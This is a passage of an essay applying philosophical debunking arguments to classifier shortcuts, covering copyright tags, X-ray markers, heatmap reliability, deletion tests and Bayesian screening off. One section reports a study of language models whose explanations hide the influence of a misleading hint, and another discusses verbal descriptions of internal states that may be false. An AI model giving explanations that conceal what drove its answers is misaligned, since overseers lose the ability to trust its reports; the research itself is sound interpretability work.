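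Classifiers fall on the easy side of this distinction. A doctor who reads "COVID-19: 97%" on a screen infers something about the patient from that reading without adopting the network's assessment of the X-ray as their own, whereas the pilot has to rely on the pilot's own reasoning. White's defence of people's beliefs therefore does not extend to a classifier's output, even if White's side is right about the pilot.

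The comparison is less clear when the doctor has also studied the X-ray. If the doctor reached a judgement independently of the output, discovering that the network relied on a marker shouldn't change it. But if the doctor saw "97%" first and then noticed a cloudiness that would otherwise have seemed unremarkable, the output has influenced how the doctor read the X-ray. Looking again without the output, or asking a colleague who never saw it, would be more useful than trying to settle the philosophical question.

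A stuck gauge is also an extreme case, since its needle never moves. A classifier with a shortcut gives different answers to different pictures. It is more like a fuel gauge wired to the trip counter by mistake, so that the needle falls with the distance driven since the last stop for fuel. A driver who always fills the tank might find this gauge accurate for years, but it would be badly wrong after a leak or a stop for only a few litres. Learning about the wiring should make the driver careful, but it would be odd to conclude that the readings had always been worthless.

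### What the cause has to be like

Kahane reduces debunking arguments to two premises. The causal premise is that something, X, explains a person's belief. The epistemic premise is that X is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin. It follows that the belief is unjustified. Steps 1 and 2 above closely match these premises, but they concern an output instead of a belief.

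Kahane holds that a debunking argument's causal premise must identify an off-track cause that rules out any contribution from causes that track the truth. This requirement is strict because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this is no reason to doubt relativity.

Classifiers have many harmless causes of the Einstein kind. The Fisher vector classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied shrinks each picture to at most 480 pixels on its longer side and analyses a grey version of it. These steps influence every output without discrediting any of them. The tag is not harmless in this way. On its own, the edited horse picture shows only that the horse was not enough without the tag, so each might have supplied part of the score. The car picture counts against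 this, because there the tag was enough without any horse, though a green meadow may have helped.

On the COVID-positive X-ray, the marker was clearly only one influence on the network's output, since swapping it reduced the network's confidence but did not change its answer. Kahane holds that when evolution has only partly shaped a moral belief, the belief's justification should fall in proportion to the off-track influence. The same seems right for outputs, although "in proportion" is vague without a way to measure that influence.

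The epistemic premise can be true even if nobody has identified the cause. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* holds that some of the empirical details matter, but it also quotes the philosopher David Enoch's remark that there is "nothing essentially Darwinian" about a well-known evolutionary argument against objective moral truths. Any other explanation of people's moral judgements would raise the same problem if the process it described didn't track the truth. Similarly, an X-ray classifier that does equally well with the lungs covered has this problem whether the real cue is a marker, the patient's posture or the contrast of the image. Users still have good reason to identify the cue, because they need to know where the classifier will go wrong.

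Kahane also warns that anyone who attacks an opponent's belief as the product of an off-track influence should first rule out that a similar influence shaped their own. Suppose the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network disagree about a picture, and someone dismisses the Fisher vector classifier's answer because it had learned to rely on copyright tags. This would be reasonable for a picture of a horse but hasty for one of an aeroplane, where the network had learned to use the padding at the edges.

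### Is this the genetic fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation were due to a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, it would be absurd to reject the views because of it. Marx gave reasons for them, and a critic has to find something wrong with those reasons.

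Kahane replies that the origin of a belief does matter in some conditions, and that it matters most when there are no further reasons to examine. The paper's main example is moral intuitions. If someone's only support for a moral belief is that it seems true, and there is a debunking explanation for why it seems true, the person has no other support for the belief.

A bare label such as "horse" comes with no argument that a critic could assess separately from the process that produced it, so it's fair to judge the label by that process. This is much less fair when an output contains its own support. If a language model writes out a proof and a mathematician checks every line, it doesn't matter whether the model found the proof by an absurd route, since the mathematician's reason for believing the theorem is the proof itself.

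The argument also allows people to look for other support. Kahane distinguishes between whether a belief is justified and whether it could be. A doctor who can no longer rely on a classifier's output can order a laboratory test, and may end up with excellent grounds for the same diagnosis. Kahane thinks there is often little point in looking for another justification once the only reason to believe something has gone. That is more convincing for abstract moral principles than for patients, because the doctor still has the reasons for ordering the X-ray, which didn't depend on the classifier.

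### Explanations that compete and explanations that don't

Every output of a neural network can be fully explained in terms of numbers multiplied and added together, without mentioning the target, such as a horse. If an explanation that left out the target were always enough to discredit an output, nobody could rely on any classifier, even one that identified horses by their outline.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss an argument of this kind about the minds of large language models. Some sceptics say that a model is just multiplying matrices, or just predicting the next piece of text, so there is no need to suppose that it believes or understands anything. They reply that such an explanation makes talk of beliefs superfluous only if accepting it requires rejecting the explanation that appeals to beliefs (the "competition" condition) and it is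 the better of the two (the "better explanation" condition). An account of someone's behaviour in terms of nerve cells doesn't obviously compete with an account in terms of what the person wanted. Both can be true, because they describe the same events at different levels.

The competition condition applies equally to shortcuts. An explanation of an output debunks that output only if it is incompatible with the model having responded to the target. "The classifier responded to the tag" competes with "the classifier responded to the horse", at least for a picture where the classifier stops answering "horse" once the tag is removed. "The network multiplied a lot of numbers" does not compete with "the network responded to the horse's outline", because a network responds to anything by multiplying numbers.

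The tag explanation also does well on the better-explanation condition. Grzankowski and colleagues object that an explanation in terms of matrix multiplication fits any output, and so predicts none in particular. The tag explanation could have been wrong, but it correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers removed or added the tag.

They do accept that some debunking explanations compete. A language model trained on many human descriptions of experiences would plausibly produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences, so its training competes with actual experience as an explanation of those descriptions.

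Whether two explanations compete also depends on the claim at stake. Suppose Hans stops after nine taps, and nine is right. "He stopped because the questioner's head jerked up" competes with "he stopped because he had worked out the sum", so it defeats the claim that he can do arithmetic. It doesn't compete with "he stopped at nine because nine was the answer", because the questioner knew the sum and the right answer was among the causes of the jerk. The child still has a reason to believe the answer. When the questioner doesn't know the answer, no such explanation is available, and the taps are not evidence for Hans's ability or for the answer.

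The ability claim can also be challenged without explaining any output. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should wonder whether the student memorised the questions or cheated, even without any evidence of how. Likewise, if a classifier does well on one hospital's X-rays and badly on another's, there is reason to doubt its abilities.

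A model's failures are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they seem, because failures can have other causes. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word in chunks rather than as separate letters. That failure reflects the form of the input more than an inability to count. The British COVID-19 models that failed on mild Spanish cases may also have lacked information they needed in their input.

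### Explanations that leave out the fact

Some debunking arguments rest on a stronger principle than competition. Kahane describes the philosopher Richard Joyce's argument that moral beliefs are undermined because explaining how people came to hold them does not require assuming they are true. Applied to classifiers, the principle would be that an output is worthless unless the best explanation of it includes the target.

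White objects to this sort of principle with the example of a belief about when the philosopher David Hume was born. Someone might believe that Hume was born in 1711 because a reference book gives that year. This explains the belief well without mentioning Hume's birth, yet nobody would say that the belief was therefore unjustified. The birth is connected to the book through parish records and biographers, but a good explanation of the belief can leave that connection out.

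Predictions about the future are an even clearer counterexample. If a program predicts from a blood sample that a patient will develop diabetes next year, the future illness can't have caused the output. The output may still be good evidence, because the patient's current physical state influences both the sample and the illness.

Step 2 therefore concerns whether the cue is connected to the target, not whether the explanation of the output mentions the target. The target may affect the cue, as the sum affected the questioner's head movements, or a common cause may affect both. A debunker who has shown only that the explanation doesn't mention a horse still has to show that the cue and the target are not connected in either way.

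### The hard case of the riding hurdles

The argument is easier to make about the copyright tag, which has so little to do with horses, than about the hurdles that the same classifier also relied on. Many of the horse pictures without a tag came from riding competitions, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the hurdles were decisive features in them, while the horses received relatively little relevance.

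Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a show-jumping event "horse", mainly because of the hurdles, and the picture does contain a horse. This output is only weak evidence that the classifier can recognise horses, because recognising a show-jumping course is a different ability. The classifier may have had some ability to recognise horses too, since it responded to the horse and rider in other pictures.

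The label claim is more difficult. Hurdles stand in a field because people want horses to jump over them, and a photographer at a competition usually waits for a horse before taking a picture. Explaining the output by the hurdles therefore doesn't rule out every explanation that involves the horse. The horse jumped, the photographer took a picture with the hurdle in the frame, and the classifier responded to the hurdle. A person who could make out only a row of hurdles in a blurred photograph could reasonably guess that it also showed a horse.

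The tag is evidence of a horse, as the hurdles are, and it became evidence in a similar way. Somebody who photographed horses put the pictures online and marked them with the tag. A picture editor who knew that a certain agency sold almost nothing but horse pictures could sensibly use the agency's tag to sort a pile of pictures. The connection between hurdles and horses is more reliable, because it depends on what hurdles are for and not on the habits of a few people on a photo-sharing site. But the difference is one of degree, and the numbered argument has no separate rule for cues that seem legitimate.

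The hurdles do show that the idea of tracking is incomplete. An output tracks the target if it would have been different had the target been absent, but a horse can be absent in more than one way. If someone erased the horse from the photograph and left the hurdles, the classifier would probably still answer "horse", though the researchers don't report trying this. If no horse had been jumping that afternoon, the photographer would probably have photographed something else, without hurdles, and the answer would have been different. The output therefore tracks the horse only if absence is understood in the second way.

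The boat class shows how much results on these two tests can differ. The Fisher vector classifier scored 70.88% average precision on boats, mostly by responding to water. In the heatmaps, the parts of a boat that covered the water often received negative relevance, meaning they counted against the answer "boat". If the heatmaps are right, an empty stretch of sea should score higher for "boat" than the same stretch with a sailing boat in front of it. The classifier would therefore do worse than chance at telling whether there is a boat on a given piece of water, even though it worked fairly well at picking out boats from a mixed set of images of cats, sofas, trains and boats.

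Which test matters depends on what the user wants to know. For someone sorting an archive of pictures that people chose to take, hurdles are decent evidence of a horse. But suppose the owner of a riding school points a fixed camera at the arena and uses the classifier to check whether a horse has got loose there at night. The hurdles are in every frame, so the classifier may well answer "horse" all night. If it does, the answer will be correct when a horse wanders in, but like the reading on a stuck fuel gauge, it will be no evidence, because the classifier gives the same answer when the arena is empty.

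## Whether the highlighted cue really produced the output

The argument against a shortcut's output starts from the claim that the cue produced it. A heatmap may not establish this, because many attribution methods calculate it from the picture's pixel values as well as the network's weights. A bright watermark with sharp edges might light up whatever the network does with it, yet people often take the highlighting as proof that the classifier used the watermark.

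### Watermarks that carried no information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training networks for which they knew whether a watermark was useful. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and laid the same translucent logo over some of them, always in the same place. In one collection, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the logo, so it was a good sign of a dog. In another, half of each had it, so it carried no information. A third collection had no logos. The researchers trained networks of the same design on each collection and tested them on all three, with these average AUCs:

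| Training pictures | Tested with logo mostly on dogs | Tested with logo on half of each | Tested with no logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Logo on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No logos | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had clearly learned to treat the logo as a sign of a dog. Those in the middle row did equally well wherever the logo appeared.

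The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse pictures. For each test picture, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the logo's area by the average for the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 without the logo and about 2 with it, whichever collection the network had learned from. The presence of a logo in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been informative or useless in training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which involves no network, gave similar maps.

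In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures, darkening half of the animal pictures in a collection and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this collection had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when lightness no longer went with the category. Darkness was as good a sign of an animal as brightness was of a vehicle, so a heatmap that showed what the networks had learned should have given both similar importance. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, even for networks trained without any altered pictures.

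The researchers also reversed how brightness was encoded in the cat and dog pictures, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed just as well, but two of the methods now gave the logo's area less importance when the logo was present than when it was absent. One was a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, while another variant of the same method still gave the area more importance when the logo was present.

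The highlighted pixels could still have affected the networks' outputs. The scores of the networks trained without logos fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dog images had one, so the unfamiliar logo did disturb their outputs. A network trained on the balanced collection may also have needed the logo's pixels to detect the animal behind it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It is unrelated to the target but helps remove interference from features that are related to it. In both cases the heatmap could correctly show that the logo mattered, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network used logos as evidence of a dog.

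The study's design also put heatmaps at some disadvantage. Clark and colleagues ignored whether each pixel counted for or against "dog", although this information might have helped to tell the networks apart. They tested only one kind of network and used the methods' default settings. All five methods gave the logo slightly more importance when it had been informative, but the difference was too small to notice in a single heatmap.

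Clark and colleagues present the horse classifier as the best-known example of the reasoning they criticise. Their criticism weakens the heatmap evidence in that case, but the conclusion still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag from a horse picture and pasted it onto a picture of a car.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test they replaced networks' learned weights with random ones, and in another they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Heatmap methods can be insensitive to both changes, according to the summary of the result in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026). Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, since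 a heatmap could change with the weights and still highlight a watermark that the network doesn't rely on.

Adebayo and colleagues returned to the subject in 2022, testing whether explanations would reveal a planted cue to someone who didn't already know what to look for. They compared explanations from networks that relied on the cue with explanations from networks that did not. The results suggested that people would struggle to find it.

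Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues followed this up in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by testing whether a program, rather than a person, could tell from explanations which networks relied on a cue. They used simple pictures of shapes with three planted cues: a small square, a stripe and faint noise over the whole picture. For each cue they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The program learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then predicted from new explanations which of the remaining networks relied on the cue. It did best with heatmaps and with lists of the most influential training examples, and it detected reliance on the square and the stripe more easily than reliance on the noise. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a cue, in a form that people can't see.

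This fits the small but consistent differences that Clark and colleagues measured. It is less helpful to someone with a single network and no suspicions about it, because the program had 140 labeled networks to learn from. Most users can get guesses from a heatmap, but they need another way to test them.

### Deleting the cue

The most direct test is to remove the cue from the picture, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the score for "horse" stays the same without the tag, the output did not depend on the tag. If the score falls, either the tag's absence or the editing itself caused the drop.

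The way a cue is removed from an image can greatly affect the test result, because something has to replace it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a part of a network that concentrated on text in the corner of chest X-rays. When they covered the text with a plain grey patch, that part concentrated on the corner even more, because the patch was itself conspicuous. When they instead used inpainting, which fills the gap with texture like that of the surrounding picture, the effect went away.

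Poolpol and colleagues measured how much a test of heatmaps can be distorted by what replaces the hidden parts of an image. They tested several heatmap methods on a model that classified breast MRI scans. For each method, they hid parts of the scan, starting with those the heatmap ranked most important, and scored how fast the model's confidence fell, with lower scores for faster falls. With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and hiding parts in random order scored 0.355. The black was far outside the range of any real scan, so hiding almost any part disrupted the model's output. When the researchers instead made the model ignore the chosen parts without painting over them, the best method scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512. Which method scored best also depended on how the parts were hidden. The model was right only 57% of the time, so the exact ranking may not hold for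 more accurate models, but black patches would probably still distort the test.

Researchers can check whether the cue itself matters by making the same edit elsewhere in the picture. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, compared swapped X-ray markers with 1,000 random patches. If deleting a random piece of grass lowers the score for "horse" as much as deleting the tag does, the test hasn't shown that the tag matters more than the grass.

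Deletion also misleads when the absence of a cue is informative. In Clark and colleagues' first collection, a picture without a logo was four times as likely to show a cat as a dog. Deleting the logo from a dog picture therefore removes a reason to answer "dog" and adds a reason to answer "cat". If the answer changes, the network did rely on the logo, but it may have recognised more of the dog than the change suggests.

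### Inserting the cue in another picture

A researcher can also add the cue to a picture of something else. If the tag makes the classifier answer "horse", pasting it onto pictures of cars, sofas and boats should raise their scores for "horse". If the scores don't rise, the tag is not enough on its own to produce that answer, at least in those pictures.

Pasting also creates odd pictures, and a classifier might react to any small bright object in a corner, so a scrambled tag of the same size and brightness would be a good control. Position matters too, because a classifier that learned about tags in the bottom left corner might ignore one in the middle. Some cues may work only in combination, as the tag and the green meadow around the car may have done.

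Even a clear result shows only how the tag can affect the classifier's output for a car picture. The classifier may still have recognised some tagged horse pictures by the horse itself.

### Altering the part of the network that carries the cue

Researchers can also alter the network instead of the picture, to test the claim that a certain internal component detects the cue and passes the information on to the output. If disabling the component doesn't change the outputs for pictures that contain the cue, the claim about that component is refuted.

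Muhumuza and Kalenzi's study shows how difficult such results are to interpret. They examined a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and uses attention heads to control which patches influence which others. One of its 144 heads concentrated on the top left-hand corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Inpainting the corner reduced the head's attention to it in 158 of the 200, which is good evidence that text or other markings there had attracted that attention.

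The researchers then disabled the same head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest conditions. If the diagnoses depended on what the head got from the corner, they should have changed mostly in the X-rays where the head had concentrated on the corner. Diagnoses changed in 4.9% of those X-rays and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more suspect heads at the same time raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

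Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network carries information about the text in so many places that enough remains after three are removed. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with a network that doesn't use the text to make its diagnoses. The inpainting showed that the text affects the head, but it didn't show that the head affects the diagnosis. The head also behaved this way in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, so it can't have begun as a way to predict disease. It may just respond to sharp contrast, much as the heatmaps in *Feature salience* did. A more useful test would be to inpaint the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it did, while disabling the heads made no difference, the information would have to be reaching the output by another route.

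A positive result also needs a control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) investigated whether language models draw on a misleading hint when they explain an answer that the hint had caused. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction (a particular pattern of change in the model's internal state) that closely matched which hint the model had seen. Pushing the state in that direction had a large effect. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the records of which hint went with which question and repeated the procedure, so that the new direction could not represent the hint. Pushing the state in the new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so a push unrelated to the hint could produce most of what had looked like the hint's influence. A more ordinary control, using a random direction of similar shape, would not have revealed this.

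Eftekharizadeh separates several claims that people often confuse. A network can contain information about a cue without using it, and disturbing a component can change the output regardless of what the component represents. When a test fails, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established", because another component might carry the cue's influence. That seems right for a claim about the whole network, but a well-controlled failure is fairly strong evidence against a claim about one named component.

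### When two cues do the same job

Every one of these tests can miss a cue when another cue can substitute for it. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 6 points for a copyright tag and 6 points for a riding hurdle, and answers "horse" at 5 points or more. It might add the two numbers or take the larger one. The table shows the scores for a picture with both cues and for edited versions of it.

| Picture | Score if the classifier adds | Score if it takes the larger |
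|---|---|---|
| Tag and hurdle | 12 | 6 |
| Hurdle only | 6 | 6 |
| Tag only | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The answer is still "horse" if a researcher deletes only the tag or only the hurdle. Someone who removed one cue at a time and looked only at the answers would conclude that neither mattered, although the classifier used nothing else. If the classifier adds the two cues' scores, a researcher who records the total can see that each cue matters, because removing either one lowers it from 12 to 6. If the classifier uses the larger of the two scores instead, the score stays the same until both cues are gone.

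The remedy is to delete cues in combination. Two cues need only the four pictures in the table, but ten would need 1,024, so in practice researchers must choose which combinations to try. Insertion helps here, because pasting the tag alone onto a picture of a car would reveal its 6 points. Insertion fails when a classifier outputs "horse" only if the picture contains both a tag and grass. Pasting a tag into a picture of a kitchen would then have no effect, while deleting either the tag or the grass from the original picture would change the answer. It therefore makes sense to run both deletion and insertion tests.

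If the second cue is the outline of the horse itself instead of the hurdle, either the tag or the outline is enough to produce the answer. The classifier still has a shortcut, and a test on pictures of cars would prove it, but it would have been right about this picture without the tag. Kahane's version of the debunking argument requires an off-track cause that excludes any cause that tracks the truth, and here the tag doesn't exclude the outline.

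Models that have learned a shortcut can probably often get the right answer without it. When Clark and colleagues removed all the logos, the networks that had learned to use them still had an AUC of 0.86, not far below the 0.90 of networks that had never seen one. They must also have learned a good deal about cats and dogs. They did worse, at 0.79, when the logos stayed but no longer favoured dogs, because the logo could then lead them to the wrong answer. Discovering the logo's influence would be a good reason to distrust these networks on a cat picture with a logo, but a much weaker reason to think that they had got a particular dog right only because of the logo.

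### Heatmaps that fall in the right place

The same standard should apply when an explanation is reassuring. If a heatmap falls on the diseased part of a lung, a doctor may take this as a sign that the model made its diagnosis for the right reason. According to The New Indian Express, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited such heatmaps in 2026. They compared heatmaps from four image-text models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with the areas radiologists had marked on thousands of public chest X-rays.

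The researchers compared the models' heatmaps with templates, made without a model, that showed where each finding appears on average. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) that on typical cases the heatmaps matched the areas radiologists had marked no better than the templates did. An enlarged heart, for example, is always roughly where the heart is, so a heatmap can cover the right place without using the X-ray. According to iXBT, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma used the individual X-ray to locate the finding only in unusual cases.

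The heatmaps also became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested to The New Indian Express that the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap could not be evidence for the diagnosis. Two radiologists preferred MedGemma's heatmaps, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked areas. The researchers thought a broader heatmap might be more useful to a doctor who needs to see the surrounding tissue. That preference is reasonable, but it has no bearing on what the model used.

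Overlap with a radiologist's marks can't settle that question either. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested it more directly, in a separate audit that also included MedGemma. They divided each X-ray into 256 squares, hid one at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the squares that mattered with the ones the heatmap highlighted. For the basic version of MedGemma, the correlation was −0.10 on one set of X-rays and +0.06 on another (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The heatmaps therefore gave almost no indication of which parts of the picture affected the answer.

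For one model in the audit, LLaVA-RAD, the heatmap had a weak positive correlation (0.14) with the picture's influence on the answer. But the picture had almost no influence, since the model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it had only the text of the question.

As described above, hiding one square at a time could make the heatmaps look worse than they are, since a cloudy patch of lung may cover several squares and any one of them might be enough to produce the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan avoided this problem in their tests of another model, CheXagent, by hiding the radiologist's whole marked area at once. On one dataset this weakened the model's answer far more than hiding a random area of the same size, but on another it made no clear difference. This showed, without a heatmap, that the model used the diseased area in some circumstances. They also found that heatmaps from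 two ordinary X-ray classifiers fell on the marked areas much more than chance would explain, so the heatmaps' failure may be specific to image-text models.

*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) examines pairs of scans where a medical image-text model answered a question wrongly from one scan and correctly from the other. The maps of where the model had attended were closely similar for the right and wrong answers, so such a map gives no reason to trust a particular answer.

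### Descriptions that identify an internal state

Explanations in words can be even more persuasive than heatmaps. In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn a language model's internal states into English. One adapted copy of the model describes an internal state in a few phrases, and another tries to reconstruct the state from those phrases alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, and the reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variation between states.

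*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that success at this task doesn't make the phrases true. The second copy needs only enough information to pick out the right state, and people often pick things out with false descriptions. "The man with the champagne" can direct someone to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water. Anthropic's researchers tried to keep the phrases readable by starting from summaries written by Claude and penalising departures from that style, but readable phrases can still be false.

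Šekrst and Geld prefer explanations that researchers can check by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside a model, and the answer changed to match. If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed. In reconstruction, by contrast, the same training shapes both the description and the test of it.

In one of their own interventions, Anthropic's researchers edited a description of a model's state, changing a reward for even numbers to a penalty. They worked out how the corresponding internal state would differ and altered the model's state by that amount. The model's outputs changed, which the researchers took as evidence that the original description had captured what the model believed before it chose. Šekrst and Geld reply that the alteration carried the content of the edited description into the model, so the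 model may have reacted as it would to being told that even numbers were penalised. On their reading, the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

This is a convincing objection to relying on the description alone. It applies less to the published case studies, because Šekrst and Geld themselves say that the researchers supported each one with some other method. Someone looking for shortcuts could do the same. If a description of a model's state mentions a hospital marking, they could delete the marking and see whether the diagnosis changes. A description that mentions only the lungs would not rule the marking out, because each autoencoder covers a single layer of the model and misses at least a fifth of the variation in that layer.

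## How much evidential weight is lost: the probability calculation

Suppose someone has deleted the copyright tag from some pictures, pasted it onto others, and confirmed that a classifier often answers "horse" because of the tag. People can calculate how much less to trust that answer if they know how often tags, horses and "horse" answers occur together, though sometimes they should trust it just as much as before.

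### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

An output is evidence for a claim if the output is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(output, if the claim is true) ÷ P(output, if the claim is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The reading on a stuck fuel gauge has a ratio of 1, so it does neither.

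Bayes' rule tells people how to use this number to revise their confidence:

odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has COVID-19, the odds are 3 to 7. A positive output with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 30 to 7, a probability of about 81%. An undercutting defeater moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, which moves the doctor's probability back towards 30%. A rebutting defeater is further evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1.

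Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* explains that the rule can compare any two hypotheses, even if they aren't opposites, by how well each predicted the evidence. We can therefore use it to judge rival accounts of how a model works, as well as what is in a picture.

### An invented archive of 1,000 pictures

The numbers in this example are invented. An archive holds 1,000 pictures, of which 200 show horses. A copyright tag appears on 40 of the horse pictures and on 2 of the others. A classifier answers "horse" for every tagged picture. It also answers "horse" for 112 of the 160 untagged horse pictures and for 40 of the 798 untagged pictures without horses.

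| Pictures | Horse pictures labelled "horse" | Other pictures labelled "horse" | Share of "horse" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 40 of 40 | 2 of 2 | 95% |
| Untagged | 112 of 160 | 40 of 798 | 74% |
| All | 152 of 200 | 42 of 800 | 78% |

The classifier answers "horse" for 76% of the horse pictures and 5.25% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of that answer is 0.76 ÷ 0.0525, or about 14.5. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a randomly chosen picture shows a horse are 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 14.5 gives about 3.6 to 1, or a probability of 78%. The table gives the same figure, since 152 of the 194 "horse" answers are right.

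"Horse" answers are right more often for tagged pictures than for untagged ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the debunking argument. The argument's second step fails here because the tag is strong evidence of a horse in this archive. It appears on 20% of horse pictures and 0.25% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 80.

The shortcut may not account for the answers on all 42 tagged pictures, because the classifier might have recognised some of those horses anyway. Suppose that, without the tags, it would have done as well on these pictures as on the untagged ones. It would then have found 28 of the 40 tagged horses, so the other 12 correct answers depended on the tag. Both wrong answers would very probably have depended on it too. About 86% of the tag-dependent answers would therefore be right, compared with 74% for untagged pictures. Without the shortcut, the classifier would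 miss 12 more horses, and the likelihood ratio of a "horse" answer would fall slightly, from 14.5 to 14.0.

However, if the 1,000 pictures were a sample from a much larger archive, the 95% estimate for tagged pictures would depend heavily on the two without horses. Three more tagged pictures without horses would lower the estimate to 89% and the tag's likelihood ratio from 80 to 32. The classifier's overall ratio would fall only from 14.5 to 13.5. A rare cue's likelihood ratio can therefore be very high but poorly measured.

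### What the discovery changes for someone who can't see the picture

Suppose a librarian gets a list of the classifier's "horse" answers without the pictures, and knows from the test that 78% of such answers are right. Hearing that the classifier relies on tags shouldn't change the librarian's confidence in those answers. The test counted every answer, including those that depended on a tag, so the 78% already reflects the shortcut's successes and failures.

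If the librarian can check a picture labelled "horse" for a tag, the probability that it shows a horse rises from 78% to 95% if there is a tag and falls to 74% if there isn't. About 22% of the "horse" answers are for tagged pictures and 78% are for untagged ones, so the weighted average of the two probabilities is still 78%. Knowing about the shortcut helps the librarian tell which answers are more likely to be correct, but it is no reason to trust the list as a whole less.

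This reasoning assumes that the librarian's confidence came from a test on the same population. Someone who never saw the test results, and trusted the classifier because it seemed to recognize horses by their appearance, would have lost their reason for trusting it. The reasoning also fails if the tags stop being correlated with horses.

### What the output adds for someone who can see the tag

Now suppose the picture is too blurred for a person to identify the animal, but the tag in the corner is legible. Someone who knows the archive can put the probability of a horse at 95% from the tag alone. The classifier's output adds no further evidence, because the classifier labels every tagged picture "horse" whether or not it shows one.

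Philosophers call this screening off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a crime. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime, the fingerprints no longer matter. In the same way, the classifier's answer suggests that a picture has features that go with horses, but someone who has seen the tag already knows about the feature that settled the answer. In symbols:

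P(horse, given the tag and the answer "horse") = P(horse, given the tag) = 40/42

The tag screens off the answer, but not the reverse. Someone who has only the answer "horse" puts the probability at 78%, and seeing the tag raises it to 95%.

People who overlook this count the same evidence twice. If they multiply the tag's ratio of 80 by the classifier's ratio of 14.5, they get a combined ratio of about 1,160 and a probability of 99.7%. They would then expect to be wrong about one tagged picture in 290, but they would be wrong about one in 21. Weatherson describes a similar worry about people who form a judgement from some evidence and then treat having made that judgement as further evidence.

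The tag screens off the classifier's answer from the presence of a horse only when the tag is present. For an untagged picture, the answer "horse" still has a likelihood ratio of about 14, so it remains useful evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Hans Reichenbach, who formalised the idea, required a common cause to screen off a correlation both when the cause is present and when it is absent. The tag fails the second condition because the classifier has other ways of finding horses.

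A model's confidence score may also give an observer more information than its label alone. The score might be higher for a picture with both a tag and a visible horse than for one with only a tag. Similarly, the marker in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-positive X-ray was only one influence on the network's output, so a radiologist who had noticed the marker might still have learned something from the score.

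### Two models with the same shortcut

When one model's answer is in doubt, a second model's agreement adds less evidence if both have learned the same shortcut than if their errors are unrelated. If the errors were unrelated, the models' likelihood ratios would multiply, and two "horse" answers with a ratio of 14.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 210.

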